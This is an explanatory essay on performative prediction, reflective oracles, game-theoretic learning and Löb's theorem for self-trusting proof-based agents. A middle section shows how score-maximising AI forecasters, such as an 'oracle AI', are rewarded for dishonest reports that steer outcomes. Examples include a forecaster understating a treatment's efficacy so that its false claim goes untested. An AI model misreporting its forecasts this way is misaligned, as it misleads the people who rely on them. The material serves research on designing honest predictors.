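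Economists debated this question long before alignment researchers did. In 1928 Oskar Morgenstern claimed that economic forecasting was impossible, because people would react to any authoritative forecast and so falsify it. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, answered him by using Brouwer's theorem to show that a correct public forecast exists whenever the outcome depends continuously on the forecast. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) point out in *Performative Prediction* that when the forecast is a single number, the intermediate value theorem from first-year calculus is enough. We made the same argument earlier by drawing a curve across a square.

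### When several beliefs are correct

Now suppose that the robot's motor turns on with probability f(p) = 3p² − 2p³, the curve we used earlier for fashions. Beliefs of 0, 1/2 and 1 are then all correct. Brouwer's theorem guarantees only that a correct belief exists, but FixDT selects the one with the highest expected utility. If a running motor is worth 10 and a stopped one 0, the three beliefs have expected utilities of 0, 5 and 10, so the robot should believe that the motor will run.

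This assumes that the robot already knows f. Demski is pessimistic about whether it could learn f from experience, because it only sees what happens at the belief it holds. Suppose it gives equal weight to the true map and to a rival, f(p) = p/2, under which the motor is half as likely to start as the robot believes. The average of the two maps has only one fixed point, at 0. The robot therefore predicts that the motor will stay off, and it does. Both maps imply this outcome, so their weights stay equal, and the robot never finds out that it could have turned the motor on.

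A commenter on Demski's post objects that every learner has this problem. For example, if standing on one's hands under a full moon would bring about utopia, none of us will ever know. Demski accepts the comparison, but he thinks FixDT makes experiments harder than usual, because a FixDT agent can't try out a belief it thinks is wrong the way an ordinary agent can try an action it expects to be bad.

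Some fixed points are easier to learn than others. If the robot starts at 0.51 and keeps replacing p with f(p), it gets 0.515, 0.522 and 0.534, and passes 0.999 on the twelfth step. If it starts at 0.49, its belief falls towards 0 in the same way. The points 0 and 1 attract nearby beliefs and the point 1/2 repels them. A robot whose belief is close to an attracting point will see outcomes that push it closer, so Demski expects that it could learn such points, but they aren't guaranteed to be the good ones.

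### Why a reward for accuracy doesn't produce honest predictions

FixDT requires the agent's belief to be a fixed point. Somebody training a predictor would have to reward it for accuracy and hope that it ends up at a fixed point. The usual reward is a proper scoring rule, which gives forecasters their best expected score when they report what they really believe. The best-known example gives a forecaster who reports probability r a penalty of (1 − r)² if the event happens and r² if it doesn't.

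Proper scoring rules are designed for forecasts that don't affect the outcome. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) study forecasts that do. Their motivating example is an "oracle AI", which only makes predictions and so might be safer than an AI that acts. They call a report honest if it is a fixed point, meaning that it matches what the forecaster believes after making it. They prove that, for any strictly proper rule, there are cases in which the only fixed point is not the report with the best expected score. They also prove that if the rule is smooth, and the map from reports to resulting beliefs is a smooth one drawn at random from a suitably spread-out distribution, the probability that the best report is a fixed point strictly between the extremes is zero.

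We can see why by going back to the drivers. Suppose we ask a forecaster for the probability that a particular driver will take the bridge, and the driver, who hears the forecast, takes it with probability f(r) = 1 − r/2. The fixed point, as before, is 2/3. If q is the true probability, the expected penalty is

q(1 − r)² + (1 − q)r² = r² − 2qr + q.

Substituting q = 1 − r/2 gives a penalty of 2r² − 2.5r + 1. The derivative is 4r − 2.5, so the penalty is lowest at r = 0.625. The driver then takes the bridge with probability 0.6875.

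| | Report | Resulting probability | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest report | 0.6667 | 0.6667 | 0.2222 |
| Best-scoring report | 0.6250 | 0.6875 | 0.2188 |

The expected penalty also equals (r − q)² + q(1 − q). The first term measures the forecast's error, and the second measures how hard the event is to predict. By reporting a little less than 2/3, the forecaster makes the driver slightly more predictable, which lowers the second term by more than it raises the first.

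The same calculus works for any smooth f. If the best report r lies strictly between 0 and 1, it must satisfy r − f(r) = f′(r) × (r − 1/2), where f′ is the slope of f. The report is therefore honest only if the forecast has no influence at that point or if r is 1/2. For a yes-or-no event and this scoring rule, showing that the incentive is wrong doesn't require topology.

The error can be much larger than in the driver example. Suppose f(r) = 0.3 + r/2, so the forecast is partly self-fulfilling and the fixed point is 0.6. An honest forecaster reports 0.6 and expects a penalty of 0.24. A forecaster that reports 1 expects a smaller penalty, 0.2, even though the true probability is then only 0.8.

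Oesterheld and colleagues also ran simulations with five possible outcomes and 948 randomly generated linear maps. The distance between the best-scoring report and the probabilities it produced, measured as the square root of the summed squared differences, averaged 0.100. This is only a rough guide to how bad the problem could be, because these are toy maps and we don't know how strongly a real system's forecasts would influence events.

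A different scoring rule can help if there are only two outcomes. Chan's *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) constructs a simple class of rules that remove the incentive to manipulate in his model. Oesterheld and colleagues show that, if we know a limit on how steep f can be, some rule will bring the best report as close to honest as we like. But the stakes under such a rule have to vary enormously, so that an error near one probability might cost millions of dollars and the same error near another a few cents. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can get arbitrarily close for every f within the limit. The impossibility proof is harder than anything in the driver example, but it relies on the geometry of curves inside a triangle, not on a fixed-point theorem.

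Even a forecaster that reported only fixed points might pick the wrong one. In another of their examples, a newspaper's AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, and forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each prove correct. Their expected penalties are 0.09, 0.24 and 0.09. A system built only to minimize its expected penalty would avoid the 60% forecast, which is the least certain, but would have no reason to prefer 10% to 90%, even though the 90% forecast makes a run likely. FixDT would choose the 10% forecast if it were given the right utilities.

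### Reaching a fixed point by retraining

A forecaster that maximises its score will usually miss the fixed point, but a less strategic one can reach it. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020), which founded the field, studies models whose predictions change the data. For example, a bank that considers an applicant risky will charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. The usual response to changing data is to retrain the model. A model is performatively stable if retraining it on the data it produces would leave it unchanged, and performatively optimal if no other model would do better when each is judged on the data it produces.

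They illustrate the difference with a biased coin. In one version, the coin lands heads with probability 0.7 + 0.2(p − 0.5), where p is the model's forecast probability of heads. If the model starts by forecasting 50%, the coin lands heads 70% of the time, so the model forecasts 70% after retraining. The coin then lands heads 74% of the time, then 74.8% after another round, and the forecast settles at 75%, which is correct. The optimal model forecasts 83.3%, but the coin then lands heads only 76.7% of the time.

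Their main theorem gives a condition under which retraining converges to a stable model. The condition depends on three quantities, ε, β and γ. ε limits how far the data can move when the model's parameters change by one unit. They measure this movement by the earth mover's distance, which is the smallest total of probability moved times distance moved that turns one distribution into the other. β limits how much the slope of the loss can change when the data change, and γ is the least amount by which the loss curves upwards as the parameters change. If ε is smaller than γ/β, each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ, which is less than 1. Retraining is then a contraction, so it converges by Banach's theorem. When the model is a single number and the loss is squared error, β and γ are equal, so ε only has to be less than 1. Both the drivers, where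 ε is one half, and the coin, where it is one fifth, meet this condition.

If any of these assumptions fails, retraining may never settle. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, gives the same condition and warning. The theorem doesn't cover large neural networks, because their loss doesn't curve upwards everywhere. In the example of the self-referential sentence, retraining from 0.3 gives 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on for ever with either the sudden drop or the steep slope, even though the slope has a fixed point at 1/2.

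The coin and driver examples show that the same squared penalty can lead to different answers. Retraining treats the last batch of data as given, while a score-maximiser accounts for how its report will affect the next batch. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call these learning and steering. Moving from 2/3 to 0.625 worsens our forecaster's fit to the existing data by about 0.0017, so learning alone would never lead it there, but the resulting change in the drivers' behaviour improves its score by about 0.0052.

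Oesterheld and colleagues conclude that, given suitable assumptions, a model should tend towards fixed points if we adjust it after each outcome to make that outcome less surprising, without crediting it for having influenced the outcome. If we instead reward the total score, or choose between training methods by how well their models score over time, we may select for models that steer outcomes. They connect this with causal decision theory, under which an agent that believes it can't causally affect what it predicts can only ratify a fixed point.

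### Predicting each action separately

A predictor can sometimes avoid the circle without finding a fixed point. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) discusses a forecast of Covid-19 cases. If the forecaster gives more than a 50% chance of many cases, the government orders social distancing and there are few. Otherwise the government does nothing and there are many. No single probability is correct. But the forecaster can make two forecasts, one for what will happen with distancing and one for without. Both can be correct, because the forecast affects cases only through the government's decision.

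Ordinary decision theory works this way. The agent predicts the outcome of each act separately and then chooses an act, so it doesn't need to predict its own choice. Boeken and colleagues show that if we know only which variables affect which, a correct conditional forecast is guaranteed to exist only if what we condition on blocks every path from the forecast to the outcome. Bob doesn't meet this condition. His confidence affects how well he jumps as well as whether he jumps, so his estimate of his chance of success "given that I jump" could still change that chance. The same is true of any agent whose beliefs someone else can read directly.

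Conditional forecasts don't fix the scoring problem either. Suppose a patient recovers with probability 50% under one treatment and 25% under another, and the doctor picks whichever treatment has the better forecast. An honest forecaster expects a penalty of 0.25. If it claims that the better treatment works only 20% of the time, the doctor picks the worse one and the expected penalty falls to about 0.19. The false claim goes untested because the patient doesn't receive the better treatment.

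Boeken and colleagues offer two remedies. We can reward the forecaster according to how well things turn out for the decision-maker, so that it has no reason to mislead her. Or we can observe several outcomes of the same forecast, estimate how much of the penalty comes from the event's unpredictability, and subtract it. In the driver example this leaves (r − q)², which is zero only at 2/3. The algebra is simple, but this remedy requires observing the same situation more than once.

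### What the topological theorem adds

Elementary methods are enough for one belief about one action. We can solve an equation, draw a graph, or, if the feedback is weak, retrain. If f is continuous but too steep for retraining, we can check whether f(p) is above or below p at the midpoint of the range and keep the half that must contain a fixed point. Repeating this twenty times locates a fixed point to within about a millionth of the range.

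These methods are less helpful when many beliefs affect one another. Suppose event A happens with probability equal to the agent's belief in B, and B happens with probability equal to one minus its belief in A. If the agent starts at (1, 0), with its belief in A written first, and keeps correcting both beliefs at once, it goes to (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and back to (1, 0). It repeats this cycle and never reaches the fixed point, where both beliefs are 1/2. Checking the two beliefs one at a time isn't enough either, because the right value for each depends on the other.

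With two simple formulas, we can still find the centre by algebra. But if an agent has thousands of interacting beliefs and will learn the map itself, we may not be able to write down the equations in advance, let alone solve them. Brouwer's theorem guarantees that if the map is continuous, at least one consistent set of beliefs exists. The designer of a FixDT agent needs this guarantee because otherwise the agent might learn something about the world that left it with no permissible beliefs. Banach's theorem can't provide it when feedback is strong, and the intermediate value theorem can't provide it directly for more than one number. Even with this guarantee, the agent would need a way to find the fixed points and enough knowledge of the world to tell which ones it can bring about.

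## How can an agent model others as complex as itself?

An agent may have beliefs about other agents, who have beliefs about it in turn. In 1993 the game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer asked when such agents can learn to predict one another. In their model, players repeat the same game forever. Each player starts with a prior, which is a probability for every strategy the others might be using, and updates it by Bayes' rule after each round. She always makes the move with the highest expected payoff, counting future rounds. Kalai and Lehrer proved that if each player's prior gives some positive probability, however small, to the strategies the others actually use (a "grain of truth"), the players learn to predict one another's moves and end up playing close to a Nash equilibrium.

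The condition is harder to meet than it sounds, because the other players are Bayesians too, so their strategies are best replies to their own beliefs. The grain-of-truth problem is to find a large set of strategies that also contains the best replies to beliefs about that set.

This is easy for small sets of strategies. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Suppose they get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. Kalai and Lehrer considered a repeated version in which every strategy is to cooperate until some round t, or until the other player defects, and then defect forever. One of the strategies sets no such round, so it defects only after the other player does. A player who expects the other to start defecting in round 10 does best to start in round 9. This reply is also in the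 set, so both players have a grain of truth whatever their priors.

In *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) point out that adding a single strategy, tit-for-tat, spoils this. Tit-for-tat cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. Once both players have defected, every strategy in the enlarged set keeps defecting. But if the other player may be using tit-for-tat, it can be worth cooperating once to get her to cooperate again, and no strategy in the set does that. We could add the missing strategy, but then each player could have new beliefs about the other, and the best replies to those beliefs may also be missing.

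Including every strategy that a computer program can follow doesn't avoid this problem. By the earlier diagonal argument, no program can predict all other programs, since another program can always run the predictor and output whichever bit the predictor gives the lower probability. A predictor that copes with every program must therefore be more powerful than any of them, so it isn't in the set, just as AIXI isn't among its own hypotheses.

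Adding an ordinary oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions no program can, doesn't solve the problem. As Kusum (2026) explains in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, the best predictor for programs with a given deterministic oracle makes forecasts that those programs can't compute. Programs with a stronger oracle can compute them, but the best predictor for those programs is again beyond what they can compute.

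### An oracle that can toss a coin

The oracle we met earlier, from Fallenstein and colleagues, avoids this regress because it may answer at random. Its questions have the form "When program T runs on input x, is the probability that it outputs 1 greater than p?" T may toss coins, and it may consult the same oracle. Write λ(1) for the probability that T outputs 1 and λ(0) for the probability that it outputs 0. The oracle is reflective if it meets two conditions for every T, every x and every fraction p between 0 and 1:

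- If λ(1) > p, it answers yes with certainty.
- If λ(0) > 1 − p, it answers no with certainty.

In all other cases it may answer yes with any probability, randomizing independently each time. If T always outputs 0 or 1, the only such case is when λ(1) is exactly p. If T sometimes runs for ever, λ(0) and λ(1) add up to less than 1, so there is a range of such thresholds p. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter version that picks a single number q from this range. The oracle answers yes for every p below q and no for every p above it, so q acts as the program's probability of outputting 1.

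We can test the definition on a program that does the opposite of what the oracle predicts. It queries the oracle on whether its own probability of outputting 1 is greater than one half, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if no. A second program makes the same query about itself but does what the oracle predicts, outputting 1 for yes and 0 for no. Let a be the probability that the oracle answers yes.

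| a | Opposite program outputs 1 with probability | Consistent? | Obedient program outputs 1 with probability | Consistent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | No | 0 | Yes |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | No | 0.3 | No |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | Yes | 0.5 | Yes |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | No | 0.7 | No |
| 1 | 0 | No | 1 | Yes |

The values 0.3 and 0.7 represent everything strictly between 0 and 1 except one half. They fail because the oracle must give one answer with certainty whenever the program's probability differs from one half. So the only consistent way to answer for the opposite program is a fair coin toss. For the obedient program there are three consistent ways, and the definition doesn't specify which one to use.

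The coin toss avoids the paradox because a program can ask the oracle a question but can't calculate a, the exact probability behind the answer. If a program could calculate a to within 1/3, it could output 0 when its estimate was above one half and 1 otherwise. Its output would then be certain, so the oracle's answer would have to be certain too, and the program would make that answer wrong. So no program can compute a reflective oracle. Asking the oracle 1,001 times and doing the opposite of the majority doesn't bring the paradox back, because if a is one half, the majority is also a fair coin toss.

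Leike and colleagues use a similar argument to show that reflective oracles do not solve the halting problem. Any program that uses a reflective oracle to decide which other programs eventually stop will be unreliable with at least one such oracle.

### Why a reflective oracle exists

There are infinitely many programs, and they can all consult the oracle about one another, so it isn't obvious that one oracle can answer every question consistently. Fallenstein and colleagues use Kakutani's theorem to prove that it can. They start with an arbitrary guess at the probability that the oracle answers yes to each question and the probability that each program outputs 1. They then define how to revise the guess.

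1. For each question, compare the program's listed probability with the threshold p. If it is higher, the new answer is yes. If it is lower, the new answer is no. If they are equal, any probability of a yes is allowed.
2. For each program, look only at its first step. If it stops there, its new probability is 1 or 0, depending on its output. If it tosses a coin, average the listed probabilities of the two programs it could turn into. If it consults the oracle, take the same kind of average, weighted by the listed probability of a yes.

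A fixed point is a guess that is one of its own permitted revisions. Every entry lies between 0 and 1, so the set of guesses is convex and, even with infinitely many entries, compact in the required sense. The permitted revisions of a guess always form a non-empty convex set, because a tie allows the whole range from 0 to 1, and the map from guesses to their permitted revisions has a closed graph. The version of Kakutani's theorem given earlier covers only finitely many dimensions, but Ky Fan extended it in 1952 to spaces like this one, so a fixed point exists.

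We still have to check that a guess which is consistent one step at a time is correct about whole programs. By considering one step, then two, then three, and so on, we find that a program's listed probability is at least its chance of outputting 1 and at most its chance of not outputting 0. For a program that always stops with an answer, these two limits meet. For a program that runs for ever they are 0 and 1, so any number between them is allowed. (Sam Eisenstat later used reflective oracles to study a topological question about spaces of agents.)

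### From the oracle to Nash equilibrium

An agent can use the oracle to choose between two acts, 0 and 1. Let u₀ and u₁ be their expected utilities, on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent describes a program that outputs 1 with probability (1 + u₁ − u₀)/2, and asks the oracle whether this probability is greater than one half. The agent takes act 1 if the answer is yes and act 0 otherwise. The probability is above one half exactly when act 1 is better, so the agent always takes a best act. The oracle's answer can be random only when the two acts are equally good.

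The program may contain other agents of the same kind, but the first agent never runs it. Each agent asks the oracle one question and then acts, so they don't get stuck simulating one another forever.

Matching pennies illustrates this. Two players each show heads or tails. The matcher wins $1 if the coins agree, and the mismatcher wins $1 if they differ. Let x be the matcher's probability of showing heads and y the mismatcher's. For the matcher, heads is worth y and tails 1 − y, so her program outputs 1 (for heads) with probability (1 + y − (1 − y))/2 = y. She shows heads if y is above one half and tails if it is below. The same calculation gives 1 − x for the mismatcher, who shows heads if x is below one half and tails if it is above. If y were above one half, x would be 1, which would make y equal to 0. If y were below one half, x would be 0, which would make y equal to 1. Both cases are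 contradictions, so y is one half. Then x must also be one half, since otherwise the mismatcher would always show the same side.

This is the game's only Nash equilibrium. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that, in general, agents of this kind play a Nash equilibrium exactly when the oracle answers their questions consistently. They also show that every Nash equilibrium of such a game comes from some reflective oracle. If a game has several equilibria, the oracle therefore determines which one the agents play.

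### A large set with a grain of truth

So far the players have known one another's programs. Leike and colleagues studied players who have to learn about one another instead. They fixed one reflective oracle and took the set of all strategies that programs with access to it can follow, which includes every computable strategy. To have a grain of truth, the set must also contain a Bayesian agent's prediction and her best reply. Without an oracle, the prediction is a problem because some programs never stop, and no program can compute how much probability is missing as a result. The reflective oracle distributes the missing probability consistently. The agent can then find her best reply by asking the oracle to compare her acts, as in matching pennies.

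They also showed that some reflective oracles are limit-computable, meaning that a program can produce successive answers to any question that converge to the oracle's, although nobody can tell at any point how close they are. At stage k, the program considers only the first k questions and rounds the answer probabilities to multiples of 1/2^k. It runs the programs those questions are about for k steps and checks that no output so far contradicts the proposed answers. It then adds the next question, revising earlier answers if it gets stuck. Each stage has finitely many options, so the program revises each answer only finitely often. The search never runs out of options because the Kakutani proof shows that a complete oracle exists.

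Wyeth and colleagues, who include two of the 2016 paper's three authors, say that paper did not fully state or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's problem because it concentrated on games whose rules the players don't know. Their 2025 paper proves that in a repeated game with known, computable rules, Bayesian players whose priors cover the whole set almost surely reach a point after which their play closely resembles an approximate Nash equilibrium. The players don't need to know that the others are Bayesian.

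Two earlier results seemed to rule this out. In one, John Nachbar listed several reasonable conditions that no set of strategies can meet together. One condition requires, roughly, that every randomising strategy has a deterministic counterpart in the set, which only makes moves that the randomising strategy makes with some minimum probability. The new set breaks this condition because it contains a strategy that, in round t, queries the oracle about the t-th program on a list of all programs and makes the opposite move to that program. Every deterministic strategy in the set is on that list, and in the round that matches its position it makes a move that the contrary strategy never makes.

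Dean Foster and Peyton Young had found a different obstacle. If we change the payoffs in matching pennies by tiny random amounts, rational players almost always fail to learn to predict each other. A rational player randomises only if her two moves are worth exactly the same to her, and after a random change they almost never are. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their setting doesn't allow payoffs to be arbitrary real numbers, and that the oracle can influence the players' beliefs enough to make the two moves exactly equal in value. This answers the objection to the theorem, but it also means that the players randomise only because the oracle balances their beliefs perfectly, which is hard to imagine in a physical system.

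Players who also have to learn the rules can keep playing badly forever, even if their priors contain a grain of truth. Leike and colleagues imagine a matcher who endlessly repeats heads, heads, tails against a mismatcher who always shows heads. The matcher wins two thirds of the time, and both could do better. But each can have a prior under which any departure from her routine is very likely to bring zero reward forever, so neither tries anything else. Thompson sampling avoids this problem. An agent using it picks a hypothesis at random, according to its current probabilities, and acts for a while as if that hypothesis were true before picking again. This makes the agent explore, and the probability that each player's strategy is close to a best reply tends to 1.

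The oracle also helps with prediction when only part of the world follows a rule. Suppose every second bit of a sequence repeats the bit before it, and the other bits follow no pattern. The usual form of Solomonoff induction, the predictor inside AIXI, can fail to learn this rule. Kusum shows that a version with a reflective oracle does learn it, because its hypotheses include one that uses the rule for the repeated bits and copies the predictor's own forecasts for the rest. If the rule takes 100 bits to describe, including a fixed overhead, the predictor will give a repeated bit a probability of one half or less at most 100 times, however long the sequence is.

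All these results assume that every agent consults the same oracle. Wyeth and colleagues call this assumption critical and admit that it's hard to justify. They find it more sensible for an agent predicting itself, and suggest more tentatively that it might suit members of a common culture or the parts of one mind. The assumption is a serious weakness because two reflective oracles can both meet the definition and still give different answers about the obedient program.

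### Agents that predict their own actions

Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), a group mostly at Google, took the idea further in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*. They start from a practical problem with reinforcement learning, which trains a system by strengthening whatever behavior earned rewards in the past. This works best if the world stays the same, but other learners change as they learn. Methods that try to anticipate these changes often assume that the other learners aren't trying to anticipate changes too. One member of the group has said that they also drew on "Embedded Agency", on Kalai and Lehrer, on the earlier work with reflective oracles and on their own neuroscience-inspired experiments with systems that predict their own actions. The group did most of its work before learning of the 2025 paper on limit-computable grains of truth.

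Each of their agent's hypotheses describes a whole universe that includes the agent. The agent predicts its own next action as well as what it will observe, and updates its beliefs on both. Its choices can therefore be evidence about other agents, and it uses them as an evidential decision theorist would. The agent must give every possible history positive probability, because otherwise it would divide by zero when it considered an act it was sure not to take.

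This changes how it plays against a copy of itself. Suppose it thinks the other player will make the same choice with probability s, whichever choice it makes. With our earlier payoffs for the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating is worth 2s and defecting is worth s + 3(1 − s) = 3 − 2s, so the agent cooperates in a single round if s is above three quarters. Both players defect in a Nash equilibrium of a single round, because each takes the other's choice as fixed.

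Meulemans and colleagues argue that agents have good reason to expect such similarities. A Solomonoff prior, like AIXI's, halves a universe's weight for each extra bit of description. Suppose it takes 30 bits to describe one agent and 5 more to say that the other is a copy. A universe with the copy then gets about 2^25, or 33 million, times the weight of one with a particular unrelated agent that takes its own 30 bits to describe. But there are a great many unrelated agents and their weights add up, which weakens the argument. The paper proves that under this prior there is always positive mutual information between the agent's policy and its environment, but that alone is not enough to take s above three quarters.

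The paper's main result about games is that if these agents have a grain of truth, their play converges, at least approximately, to what the paper calls a subjective embedded equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, each agent's policy is the best reply to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its choices are related to those of others. The equilibrium is subjective because these beliefs may be wrong. For example, an agent that always cooperates never finds out what the other would have done if it had defected, so it may go on cooperating because of a mistaken belief. The paper's proof of convergence to an equilibrium based on the true similarities requires further conditions.

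The agents also need a set of hypotheses that gives them a grain of truth. The paper shows that reflective oracles can provide one, and it proposes an alternative, the reflective universal inductor. This predictor covers a very wide range of universes, including all the computable ones, and the agents in those universes can use it too. Its forecasts depend on what happens in each universe, which depends on its forecasts, so it has to be a fixed point. Meulemans and colleagues prove that such a predictor exists, but no program can compute it, because of the same diagonal argument.

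The paper also suggests that its agents are a good theoretical model for AI agents built on foundation models, the large neural networks trained to predict text and other data. These networks can predict a single sequence of actions and observations, and they estimate conditional probabilities, the kind an evidential reasoner needs. The two kinds of agent are alike in what they predict, but the convergence theorems assume exact Bayesian updating, a suitable prior and planning based on the resulting forecasts. We can't infer from the theorems that a trained network will have a grain of truth or cooperate with a copy of itself.

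### How far simpler methods go

If a game is finite and everyone knows its rules, ordinary game theory is enough, as we saw when we solved matching pennies with a few inequalities. Ordinary games can also replace part of the oracle. Fallenstein and colleagues consider a finite list of n questions about programs, where each program consults the oracle at most B times and only about questions on the list. They construct a game with n × (2B + 1) players, each with two moves. Any Nash equilibrium of that game gives consistent answers to the questions. For the program that does the opposite of what the oracle predicts, three players are enough. The proof still relies on Nash's theorem, but it no longer needs infinitely many dimensions.

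We can also limit how deeply the players reason. Suppose two firms sell the same product, which costs them nothing to make, and the price is 12 minus their total output. If one firm makes q units, the other earns most by making (12 − q)/2. A firm that expects its rival to make nothing makes 6 units. A firm that expects its rival to think this way makes 3, and further steps give 4.5, 3.75 and 4.125. Five steps of reasoning therefore come close to the equilibrium of 4. As in the drivers' example, this works because the best reply is a contraction.

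In matching pennies, the same method cycles forever, as it did for the agent with two interdependent beliefs. Using limited depth to model an equal is also a problem, because two players who reason to the same depth are both wrong if each assumes that the other reasons one step less than she does.

Players can often do without this kind of reasoning by learning from experience. In fictitious play, each player counts the other's past moves and makes the best reply to their frequencies. Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that when two players have opposed interests, as in matching pennies, these frequencies converge to an equilibrium. Lloyd Shapley later found a game with three moves for each player in which the frequencies cycle forever. Players can also learn by switching more often to moves they regret not having made. In any finite game, this leads their overall pattern of play towards a correlated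 equilibrium, in which nobody gains by ignoring a shared signal such as a traffic light. Sergiu Hart and David Schmeidler proved in 1989, without using a fixed-point theorem, that correlated equilibria exist.

These methods need many rounds, and the players treat the past as a guide to the future even while their opponents are adapting to them. The methods also don't answer Kalai and Lehrer's question of whether fully Bayesian players can hold consistent beliefs about a wide range of strategies that includes their own. Before reflective oracles, people had found only small sets of strategies that meet this condition, and Wyeth and colleagues count 22 years between the question and the first rich set. The construction of that set relies on the fixed-point theorem, and no simpler construction has replaced it.

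A reflective oracle is a consistent ideal that no machine can reach. A program can at best approximate one, without ever knowing how close it is. If a designer stops the search early, the resulting system runs other programs for a limited number of steps and may be wrong about what they would do after that. The convergence theorems don't apply to that system, so the designer would have to find out by experiment whether it does better than a simple learner.

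## What goes wrong when an agent reasons by proof about itself?

No program can compute a reflective oracle, but a program can still learn about itself and other programs by reading their code and proving theorems about it. Proof is appealing for safety because if an agent proves from true assumptions that an act is harmless, then the act is harmless. Around 2013, MIRI's researchers studied agents that act only on proof and found that they run into problems when the proofs are about the agents themselves. These problems follow from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955.

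Suppose the agent proves things in a formal system T, such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers. We can encode programs and proofs as numbers, so T can express claims like "this program outputs 5" and "this sentence has a proof in T". Logicians write □P for "P has a proof in T".

If the axioms of T are true, then everything T proves is true, so □P → P ("if T proves P, then P") holds for every sentence P. But by Löb's theorem, T proves □P → P only if it also proves P. For example, let P be Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If T can't prove the conjecture, it also can't prove "if T proves Goldbach's conjecture, then the conjecture is true."

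### Deriving Löb's theorem

The derivation needs three facts about T:

- (a) If T proves X, it also proves □X. Checking a proof is a mechanical task, and T can describe the check.
- (b) T proves □(X → Y) → (□X → □Y). If we have proofs of X → Y and of X, we can join them to get a proof of Y.
- (c) T proves □X → □□X. This is fact (a) again, but proved inside T.

It also needs the diagonal trick. For any sentence P, we can write a sentence L that T proves equivalent to "if L has a proof, then P". L can refer to itself because it contains instructions for reconstructing its own text, much as the program g ran on its own text earlier.

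Now suppose that T proves □P → P. It can then prove each of these lines:

1. L ↔ (□L → P), by the choice of L.
2. □L → □(□L → P), from line 1 by facts (a) and (b).
3. □L → (□□L → □P), from line 2 by fact (b).
4. □L → □□L, by fact (c).
5. □L → □P, from lines 3 and 4.
6. □L → P, from line 5 and the supposition that □P → P.
7. L, because line 6 is what L is equivalent to.
8. □L, from line 7 by fact (a).
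9. P, from lines 6 and 8.

An old paradox has the same structure. It uses the sentence "If this sentence is true, the Moon is made of cheese." If the sentence is true, then the Moon is made of cheese. That is what the sentence claims, so it is true, and therefore the Moon is made of cheese. Arithmetic avoids this paradox because the argument there uses provability instead of truth, and line 6 is available only when T proves □P → P.

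Gödel's second incompleteness theorem follows. If P is "0 = 1", which is false, then □P → P means that T does not prove 0 = 1, which is to say that T is consistent. So if T proves its own consistency, it also proves 0 = 1.

### Why a proof-based agent can't approve its successor

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff applied the theorem to self-improving AI in a 2013 draft, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. A property "tiles" if each version of an agent passes it on to the next.

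Imagine a program that runs a reactor and takes an action only after proving in T that the action is safe. It now has the chance to replace itself with a faster program that uses the same rule and the same system T. This ought to be an easy decision. For any action b that the successor might take, the old program reasons as follows:

1. It reads the successor's code and proves that if the successor does b, then □(b is safe).
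2. To approve the successor, it has to prove that if the successor does b, then b is safe.
3. It could get from line 1 to line 2 if T proved □(b is safe) → (b is safe).
4. By Löb's theorem, T proves this only if it already proves that b is safe.

The old program can therefore approve only actions that it could have proved safe individually. This defeats the purpose of building a faster successor, which is to find good actions that the old program would not have found. The old program fails to meet what *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) calls the Vingean principle, that an agent must be able to trust a successor without predicting what the successor will do.

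The old program can get round the obstacle by using a stronger system than its successor. Let T₁ be T plus the sentence □P → P for every P, where the box still refers to proof in T. A program that uses T₁ can approve a successor that uses T, because it has line 3 as an axiom. But the successor then faces the same obstacle. If we stack up 100 such systems, the program can rewrite itself 100 times, losing one level of reasoning power each time, and then it has to stop.

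The obstacle is more than a technicality, because an agent that simply trusts proofs in its own system can put off a task forever. Yudkowsky described an agent that has to press a button some day, where any day will do. Each morning it may leave the button alone if it can prove that somebody will press it later. It reasons that tomorrow's version will either press the button or have a proof that a later version will. If it trusts that proof, it concludes that the button gets pressed in both cases, so it doesn't press it today. Every later version reasons the same way, and nobody ever presses the button.

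### Five dollars or ten

In the other problem, a program can take a five-dollar or a ten-dollar bill and always takes the five. A is the bill it takes and U is the money it gets, so U is 5 if A is 5 and 10 if A is 10. The program searches for proofs of sentences of the form "if A = 5 then U = x, and if A = 10 then U = y". If it finds one where x is greater than y, it takes the five. If the search ends without one, it takes the ten.

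Let P be the sentence "if A = 5 then U = 5, and if A = 10 then U = 0". Demski and Garrabrant show that the agent will prove it:

1. Suppose P has a proof that the agent's search will reach.
2. Then the agent takes the five.
3. So U = 5, and the first half of P is true.
4. "A = 10" is false. In logic, "if X then Y" counts as true whenever X is false, so the second half of P is true as well.
5. Therefore, if P has a proof, P is true. T can carry out this reasoning, because it can describe both the agent and the universe.
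6. By Löb's theorem, T proves P.
7. The agent finds the proof and takes the five.

Strictly, "has a proof" must mean "has a proof short enough for the search to find". A version of Löb's theorem covers this too, if the search is long enough. The theorem can also help an agent, as when two programs that read each other's code use it to cooperate.

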